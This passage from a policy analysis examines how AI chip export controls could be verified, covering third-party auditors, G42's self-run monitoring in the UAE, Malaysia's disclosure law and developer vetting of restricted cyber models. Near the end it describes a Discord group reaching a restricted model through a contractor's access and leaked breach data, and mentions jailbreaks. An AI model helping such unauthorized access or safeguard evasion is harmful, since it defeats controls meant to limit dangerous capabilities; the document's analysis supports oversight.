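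ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* also focuses on bulk diversion. It estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. If each inspection means locating one chip picked at random, 5,000 inspections have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip when 460 in every million are missing. Aarne and Grunewald would make 840 inspections a year for a million chips, about a sixth as many, but each of theirs would be a far bigger job.

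Auditors would often detect a diversion too late for anyone to recover the chips. Even if every visit covers 7,100 chips, half of all diversions would still be undiscovered after six weeks, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro servers reached China within a few weeks. The auditor's report would mainly help BIS stop the next delivery and find the people responsible.

The 95 per cent figure also applies only to chips that have left the building. To cover a change of user, the audit plan would have to include the operator's contracts, allocation logs and ownership files.

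### Whether $3,000 pays for an inspection

Aarne and Grunewald put the cost of inspections at about $2.5 million a year per million chips. With 840 inspections a year, that is just under $3,000 each. They give the total as roughly 0.005 per cent of the chips' price, which implies about $50,000 per chip.

If two inspectors each cost $1,000 a day, $3,000 pays for one day on site and half a day of preparation and writing, with nothing left for flights. A site with 7,100 chips has nearly 900 servers, so two inspectors dividing them over an eight-hour day would have a little over a minute for each. They could scan the labels in that day, but they couldn't also open machines, check attestations one by one and read the tenants' contracts.

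The figure looks plausible for a firm with local staff in a place like Johor, where many data centres are close together and inspectors already know the buildings. It looks too low for inspectors who fly in to visit one isolated site, or for an audit that covers users as well as machines.

The scheme would be cheap even if the estimate were far too low. At $30,000 per inspection, it would cost about $25 million a year per million chips, or $25 per chip, which is 0.05 per cent of the purchase price. Cost therefore seems a weak reason to reject the idea, at least for goods as expensive as AI chips.

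Aarne and Grunewald regard their cost estimate as an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. But an auditor can also cut costs by doing less work, and an importer with something to hide would willingly pay for a less thorough audit.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to report what the client wants. If it reports a missing server, it may lose that client and put off others. Bribery is also a danger, because the hardware is worth far more than the audit fee. At $50,000 per chip, a site with 7,100 chips holds $355 million of hardware, and the auditor earns $3,000 for inspecting it.

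An audit firm that depends on one importer's repeat business for its income might pass the independence test that the January rule sets for laboratories. The test rules out a financial stake in the recipient, but an audit fee presumably doesn't count as one.

Existing export audits give some reason for concern. In September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee urged chipmakers to audit all their distributors every year. Carlson and Huneke, in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, note that the subcommittee's report quotes an audit official who admitted that distributor audits were "scripted" and "not difficult". They expect that if a few bad actors account for most diversion, applying easy audits uniformly would have no appreciable effect on it. They also warn against relying on end-use certificates, because smugglers will sign them as readily as honest buyers will.

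Carlson and Huneke would direct audits towards the greatest risks. They suggest, for example, looking for new customers who "picked up the slack" after export controls ended sales to old ones. This targeting should find more violations per visit than random selection if the auditor's suspicions are sound. But a host that looks respectable would have little reason to fear an audit, so a sensible plan would mix targeted and random visits. Both kinds of visit work only if the auditor reports what it finds.

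### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions on three visits a year and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

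This scheme already had much of what the export-auditor proposal includes. The regulator certified audit teams, renewed their certificates every two years and could remove those that filed false reports. It also set limits that the export proposal, as outlined, lacks. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

Auditors still misreported, and some were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and her co-authors estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample.

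The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. Each plant in the reformed system had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without notice, typically about ten days later.

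In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked plants in both groups, which allowed a direct comparison:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
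|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Re-check dust readings in the same range | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. At plants that hired their own auditor, the auditors reported 7 per cent of dust readings above the limit, while the re-checks found 59 per cent above it.

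Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could offset an auditor's higher pay with a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would be a weak incentive for accuracy if a lenient auditor could still win more clients. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

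The reforms didn't eliminate false reporting, as the 39 per cent in the table shows. Each year, about 30 per cent of the plants in the reformed system submitted no audit report. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the law applied to them.

The plants in the trial also differed from a data centre abroad. They were small and medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital each. The regulator could punish them directly, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. BIS has no such power over a data centre operator in Malaysia, and the operator has far more money at stake.

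### Which remedies would suit data centres

Random assignment would be the simplest to adopt. BIS could assign the importer an auditor from the accredited list as a condition of the licence or the exception. This would reduce the competition for clients that Aarne and Grunewald hope will drive innovation. Firms could instead compete for a share of the assignments, with BIS judging them on price and on how accurate their reports prove when re-checked.

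BIS would have to exclude firms that do other business with the operators they audit. A large accounting firm may well advise the same operators on tax or acquisitions. Duflo and colleagues note that American law already restricts the other services a financial auditor may sell to its clients, though it still lets the client choose and pay the auditor.

A central pool would also be practical. At $3,000 per inspection, the levy would be $2.50 per chip per year, and even ten times that would be a minor expense for the buyer. The agency would have to set the fee high enough to pay for a real inspection, since Gujarat's market price had fallen below the cost of honest work. The $900 fee there covered three one-day visits and laboratory tests, which suggests that using local inspectors can keep inspections inexpensive. BIS might need new legal authority to collect the levy.

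Re-checking 20 per cent of 840 inspections would mean 168 extra visits a year per million chips. A second accredited firm that never audits the same host could make most of them, as the engineering colleges did. Chips are in one respect easier to re-check than factory emissions, because a particular chip is either present and able to attest to its identity or it isn't, while emissions vary from week to week and two honest inspectors can get different readings. The operator would have to log every removal so that the second inspector could tell a repair from an omission. To re-check users, the second firm should ask for the tenant list as of the day of the first visit.

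BIS could also test for lazy auditors more cheaply by adding a few invented serial numbers to the inventory it gives them. An auditor who looked for the chips would report those missing, while one who copied the list would certify chips that never existed. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for this kind of test by the economist Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A colluding host could defeat this by telling the auditor which numbers were false, so the test couldn't replace independent visits.

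Any bonus should reward agreement with the re-check, as in Gujarat, and not the number of violations reported, which would encourage auditors to invent some. But a bonus of a few hundred dollars is small compared with the bribe that an operator with hundreds of millions of dollars of chips could offer. The threat of a heavy fine or of losing all future assignments would do more to deter a large firm. BIS (2026) reports imposing a $252 million penalty on the equipment maker Applied Materials for exports to a company on the Entity List, so BIS penalties can be far larger than an audit fee.

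### When the host state refuses entry

A private auditor can enter a data centre because the operator or importer has agreed to it by contract, but a government can still block the visit by forbidding it or refusing visas. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers were delivered, the proposed rate would require about 740 inspections a year, and each would need China's consent. BIS approved only 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in five years.

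Hiring local inspectors may not avoid the problem. Carlson and Huneke observe that China has obstructed its own nationals who help with other countries' compliance rules, even outside China. They also point out that the US Department of Homeland Security doesn't accept audits alone as proof of due diligence on forced labour in Xinjiang, and thinks audits there may not be credible evidence. The Commerce Department co-issued the advisory behind this position, so it might take the same view of chip audits in China.

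An auditor barred from the building can still use some remote methods. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited auditors direct video inspections and randomly select, by serial number, the chips that owners must send to an American embassy. But these methods, like delay measurements, need the operator's cooperation, and a state that bars inspectors could also forbid its operators to send them chips, video or signals.

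Documents held elsewhere are harder for the state to withhold. The auditor could randomly sample chips and compare their licences and invoices with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. BIS would have to give the auditor secure access to confidential export filings. At best, this check shows that the chips arrived. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents, and think it would be useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

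If the auditor still cannot verify the chips, it should report that. Under a licence exception, BIS could make an importer without a completed audit automatically lose the exception and need a licence for its next delivery. That could be faster than the present policy on blocked checks, which has two 60-day waits, but it wouldn't bring back the chips already delivered. BIS would have more influence before the first shipment, when it could require the host government's written consent to inspections and hold back part of the order until the auditor had made a successful visit.

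The detection rate would also have to account for refusals of access. If a state bars auditors from sites that hold a fifth of the chips, a 95 per cent chance of detection at the remaining sites becomes 76 per cent overall. The chance could be much lower for diverted chips, because a state protecting a smuggler would bar auditors from the sites where chips are missing.

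## Assurance run by the host: the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia

A host that would rather not admit foreign inspectors to its data centres can offer to supply the evidence itself. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has announced a monitoring system that it would build and run, and that is meant to show American officials where its chips are and who uses them. Malaysia's government plans instead to collect data from data centres that it doesn't own.

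### G42 and its agreement with Microsoft

G42 is hard to separate from the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. G42 (2025) describes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a 1-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI.

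Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 in April 2024, along with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and both governments were closely consulted. The embassy doesn't explain who checks compliance or what happens after a breach.

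In practice, Microsoft has served as a witness. G42 told visiting American scholars that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials told them that Microsoft staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. The scholars' account appears in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board. Microsoft can see more of G42 than an embassy officer could, but it is an investor and business partner, so its testimony has much the same weakness as Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips.

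CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, on a trip that the UAE embassy helped arrange. Company representatives told them that the centre's security matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but questioned whether commercial standards would be enough against state-sponsored attackers.

### What G42 has announced and what it runs

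G42 calls its existing security and compliance rules the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). In November 2025, it said the RTE had approval under BIS guidelines and would govern the American chips the company was about to receive. G42 lists restrictions on who can enter the site or log in, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures to keep controlled chips apart from other systems. These controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures.

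On 23 February 2026, G42 announced an assurance framework to go on top of the RTE. It would verify the location and physical control of each chip, track authorised use, and present the results to the American authorities in a shared view, or "common operating picture". G42 also planned to use cryptography to track the chips' work down to individual tokens.

All of this was an intention in February. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee the next day that it was "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". The UAE embassy, in a text that also covers events of July 2026, writes that G42 "is piloting" the shared view. The embassy describes the tracking of every token as if it were already running, but gives no results and doesn't identify the "US partners" who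 can see the data.

The evidence of actual use is strongest for the RTE. G42 had promised to run advanced Nvidia chips inside the RTE, and the UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that the first batch of such chips had arrived. The public statements support calling the shared view a pilot, but they don't establish that token tracking works or that anyone outside G42 has tested it.

G42 would collect most of the data itself. The table sets out how a dishonest host could falsify each safeguard.

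| Safeguard | Who collects the data | How the host could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | G42 | Control the servers that time the chips' replies |
| Access controls and logs | G42 | Edit the log, or admit one user under another's name |
| Cryptographic tracking | G42 | Sign a false description of a job |
| Shared view | G42 supplies it and American officials read it | Leave chips or users out |
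| Microsoft agreement | Microsoft and G42 | Show Microsoft's staff only some of the sites |

Cryptography removes some of these opportunities. A digital signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but a job that G42's staff recorded under the wrong tenant would still carry a valid signature. The protection depends largely on who holds the keys, which G42's announcement doesn't specify. If the keys were built into the chips, BIS ran the timing servers, and G42 sent its records as the work happened, G42 couldn't rewrite last month's records after a tip-off.

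Tracking every job could also help reveal hidden tenants. G42's newest American chips came from a few suppliers, whose delivery records give BIS a count that G42 doesn't control. If suppliers had delivered 35,000 chips and the shared view covered only 33,000, officials would know to ask about the other 2,000. Token counts would add less, because they measure how much text a model has handled, not who asked for it.

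G42 offers regulators "structured engagement channels", which do not amount to a right to make unannounced visits. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, who still needs the company's consent to enter. Helberg called the framework voluntary, so G42 could presumably switch off the shared view without breaking the law, unless a licence or contract requires G42 to keep it on. The United States could penalise G42 only through its control over future deliveries.

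### The American approvals

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, on the condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". NDTV Profit, relaying Bloomberg, reports that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the specific security conditions. Without knowing the conditions, an outsider can't judge whether G42 complies or what it would lose by refusing to report.

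In July 2026, BIS dropped the licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to UAE government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and its cloud division, Core42 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other Emirati companies can apply to join the list, and BIS considers their compliance record. BIS did not make the RTE or the assurance framework a condition of G42's place on the list.

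This weakens one means of enforcing assurance, because BIS can attach reporting duties to a licence only when a shipment needs one. The conditions on the chips approved in 2025 presumably still apply.

The rule also leaves some doubt about whether remote users must be on the approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that the final recipient of the chips and all end users must be on the list, but purchasers and intermediaries need not be. If BIS follows its old cloud guidance and doesn't count remote customers as end users, a company could rent capacity from Core42 without being on the list.

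The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to the UAE but keeps an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. BIS stated in July that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of its regulations, which include the new limit of 12 million TPP for restricted-country companies. Despite the exception, G42 therefore appears to need a licence to exceed that limit, as any other host would. If G42 won't tell its suppliers how it screens its customers, they also face the presumption of knowledge. This is the clearest penalty G42 faces for withholding this information, and it applies whether or not the shared view ever works.

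G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know how the companies could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. On 4 November, G42 said only that it would comply with all applicable requirements.

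A change of incorporation alone would leave the same people in charge of the logs. A sale to an American company would do more, because the new owner would have its own business at risk under American law. If G42 applies for renewal instead, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, so G42 would need to apply by early March to be sure of an answer in time. When it does, BIS could ask for the results of the pilot.

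### The officials' case

American and Emirati officials can fairly argue that a working shared view would give BIS more information than it gets about almost any other host. An end-use check shows only what was in the building on one day. Helberg told the committee that G42's system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance". Even a system that G42 could falsify would make cheating harder, because G42 would have to keep its false records consistent every day with the suppliers' deliveries and what Microsoft's staff saw.

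G42 also has a strong reason to comply with American export controls, because it needs many more chips to fill its campus. American pressure has already had some effect, such as the removal of the Huawei equipment. Helberg said the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that closer export ties would improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Microsoft and Nvidia had warned that strict controls would push America's allies towards Chinese suppliers.

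The embassy adds that American border officers already inspect travellers at a facility in Abu Dhabi. That precedent may support a stronger arrangement than the one G42 proposes, because the American officers do the checking themselves.

### The critics' case

Critics can point to G42's divestment from China. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. Bloomberg later reported that G42's holdings in Chinese companies had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. G42's claim could therefore be accurate while Sheikh Tahnoon kept influence over the shares. A tenant list could mislead in a similar way if it named a real Emirati company that was renting the chips for someone else.

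The host may also have the skills to tamper with its own system. CSIS cites a Wired article on hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. It adds that after DarkMatter was dissolved, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The framework also covers only G42's infrastructure. As of 2021, the state telecoms company e&, which works with both Microsoft and Huawei, owned 40 per cent of the developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

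Another objection is that Washington might not act on adverse findings. Officials had disagreed over licences for G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official said the July rule left no room for such debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Senator Elizabeth Warren alleges that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, which she calls "the Trump crypto company". If she is right, the restricting authority, like the host, has a conflict of interest. The UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that belongs to none of the multilateral control regimes.

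None of this proves that G42 has admitted a barred customer. But the critics seem right that G42's system is much less likely to reveal a tenant whom G42 or the Emirati state wants to hide, which is the point that matters most for verification. The system could catch a tenant who deceives G42 or an employee who lets in a friend. BIS could learn more by running its own test, such as having an agent rent chips through a front company and checking whether the shared view shows the real owner. Even that would test how carefully G42 checks its customers more than whether it would conceal one.

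### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's government has very little information about who uses the country's data centres. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't oblige data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, which addresses smuggling but not remote access.

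On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know each data centre's location and the operators and large cloud companies involved. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* reports that 55 of the 117 approved projects were running.

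The operators would report on themselves, but the state could check their reports against customs records and electricity meters. An operator that claimed to have 10,000 chips but used almost no power would have to explain where they were. It might say they were still in crates, since chips can be switched on long after they are imported.

Electricity use can't give an exact count of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips don't necessarily draw their rated power. Suppose the chips alone in a building draw 5 megawatts. If they are H100s, which are rated at 700 watts, there could be about 7,900 of them running at 90 per cent of that rating or about 14,300 averaging half of it, so the removal of 2,000 chips could easily go unnoticed.

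Johari later narrowed the plan. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that operators will have to declare only chips subject to American export controls. This reduces their paperwork but weakens the power test. An operator could re-export 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s, rated at 1,000 watts each, and replace them with undeclared chips that draw the same total of one megawatt.

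Another of Johari's measures may unintentionally discourage smuggling. Data centres will have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for 100. This would make it more expensive to keep a large, empty hall as cover.

Malaysia's trade ministry already visits data centres as part of its regular monitoring. Johari did not say whether the new law would provide for inspections, with or without notice, or whether operators would have to report serial numbers. He offered to confirm information for the American authorities on request. BIS would then receive the Malaysian government's answer, and an outside verifier would still need the underlying records to check it.

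The largest gap is information about customers. In late November, the ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, although it planned to collect them under the new duty. An analyst told The Straits Times that operators had never had to disclose this information and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Some operators are only landlords and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The analyst suggested a secure, confidential channel for reporting to the authorities.

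The Malaysian state doesn't own these operators, but it has reason to want them to succeed. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Its handling of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, suggests some reluctance to scrutinise companies closely. Johari said on 12 November that he had no plans to investigate. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day, his ministry denied having cleared the company. After BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve it or the six other listed companies.

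This suggests that Malaysia can act quickly when Washington names a company but can't yet identify one itself. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Operators serving large Chinese customers need their American licences by mid-February, so BIS will probably have to decide on those applications before the bill's disclosure rules become law.

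## Checking who gets access to restricted AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models to the general public with safeguards, meaning training and filters that make the models refuse dangerous requests. They loosen those safeguards for vetted customers, mainly people who look for security holes in software. Each company both sets the restrictions and hosts the models.

A restricted model can differ from the public one by as little as a setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and only vetted users can access Mythos. OpenAI likewise has a single GPT-6 Astra model, which refuses fewer requests from approved customers. To admit a user, either company only changes an entry in its own systems.

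### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded it in August 2026, when many security teams found that AI models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI launched Astra to Daybreak customers first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

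The programme has two tiers. In the lower one, Daybreak Blue, several OpenAI models refuse fewer requests, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Only Daybreak Red loosens Astra's safeguards, for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI also gives Red customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

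Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have access as an exception. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. It then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. These criteria are broad enough that a rejected applicant would struggle to show that OpenAI had misapplied them.

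Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. A key is harder to share with strangers than a password, but its owner can still lend it or type in someone else's questions.

When OpenAI approves an organisation, the account owner switches Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. OpenAI therefore relies on the organisation to choose suitable users, much as an exporter relies on an operator to screen tenants.

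OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for others. It makes an exception for members of a partner programme, who use its models to serve their own customers. OpenAI publicly names some partners, including the internet company Akamai. A complete list of recipients would also have to include at least those partners' customers who can send requests to the model.

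OpenAI discloses less about monitoring than about admission. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which a developer stores none of a customer's requests, so OpenAI presumably keeps most Daybreak requests for some time. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI's programme overview describes no procedure for removing a customer, but OpenAI gave individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements or lose access.

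### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic publishes more detail. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its scheme for security work into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Finding weaknesses and responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on ordinary systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
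| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Certificates, a public track record or past test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

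All three tiers include Mythos models. On its product page, Anthropic describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations, but under the programme's rules an individual bug hunter with an ordinary subscription can apply for it through Defense Access. That tier has tighter safeguards, but the number of people who can use some version of Mythos could still grow very quickly.

Evidence for the higher tiers should come from sources that Anthropic can check independently, such as a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without the standard accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent work. These requirements would stop a shell company set up last month, but probably not one that waited a year and hired two qualified testers.

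Applicants also have to declare that they have certain security measures, which for Red Team Access include background checks on staff and control over the devices staff use. Anthropic can enforce some of its rules automatically. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic has no comparable way to confirm that a background check took place.

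Customers can use the model to serve their own clients once Anthropic has approved the service. In a managed service, the customer's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. That work could include a list of unpatched holes in a rival's software, yet the client's name may never appear in Anthropic's account register. A verifier would therefore need to ask about a testing firm's clients, just as the November chip rule covers computing done "for" a restricted company.

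Anthropic stores requests to Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it expects to have people review what its automated systems flag. Customers who already have zero data retention can keep it. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero retention with automated monitoring, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). The requests would stay on storage the customer controls.

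An outside auditor who visits every six months would find stored requests from only about the last month. Under the new system, the auditor might have to ask the customer for them instead. The developer could partly solve this by keeping a smaller record for longer, with only the account, time and tier of each request.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

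### What the public knows about recipients

Before these tiers, Anthropic distributed Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 with an early version called Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 unnamed others. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. They included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

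That made about 200 recipients, so Anthropic's launch announcement had named roughly one in 18. Some of the others have probably announced their own participation. The existing members have since moved to Specialized Access, where 200 organisations with 25 users each would be 5,000 people. Neither developer's programme rules list the approved organisations, and only the developer can link an approval to the accounts that use it and to what those accounts ask the model to do.

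Cloud companies also hold some of this information. Anthropic's customers can reach Mythos through Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Those companies' bills and account records would give a verifier a second source for that part of the list, though all three are Glasswing partners and so are not disinterested. The records wouldn't cover customers who go directly to the developer.

### The Discord group

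The best-known case of access by people outside the approved list began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model for two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data breach at the AI training company Mercor to guess the model's online location.

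The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly strong evidence for its account. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the access went any further. Anthropic did not confirm the group's account in that statement, so the case remains unconfirmed.

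If the report is right, Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners could have been accurate throughout. The requests came through a contractor who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models, so the logs may well have recorded an approved source. The group also did not use the model for cyberattacks, so its requests would have been harder for misuse monitoring to detect. A verifier would have needed to check who was actually using the model.

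David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but offered no direct evidence. His point about the number of people with access is more useful, and Anthropic's later user limits address it in the two higher tiers.

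### Disputes over who belongs on the list

In June 2026 the US government temporarily controlled who had access to some AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, which it said was the only way to ensure compliance (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)).

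The order suggests that Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, since it could presumably have kept serving them if it had been able to identify them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Even the identity check in Anthropic's present programme accepts a driving licence, which usually doesn't show the holder's nationality.

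The government acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks, which get a model to bypass its safeguards. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks" and that he could change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US institutions. The public did not learn which ones, and Fatimah (2026) described the selection as unclear in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's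 Mythos AI model*.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department lifted the controls on both models four days later. For those four days, an authority outside the company had a complete list of the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, but it would still have needed Anthropic's logs to find out whether anyone else was using the model.

Semafor reports that one of the government's concerns was that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners officials thought were too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. The coverage doesn't establish what the links were, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published the vetting file. European officials and other allies complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners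 on the same day as Lutnick's letter.

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Access is valuable because it may help a company find its own security weaknesses before an attacker does. If the developer publishes neither the applications nor the reasons for its decisions, an outsider can't tell whether it granted access for security reasons or as a favour to a good customer.

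Anthropic wrote in April that an independent third-party body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it did not say that this body should choose the recipients. In October, Anthropic was still choosing them itself, and the US government was involved only in the top tier.

### Who could check the list from outside

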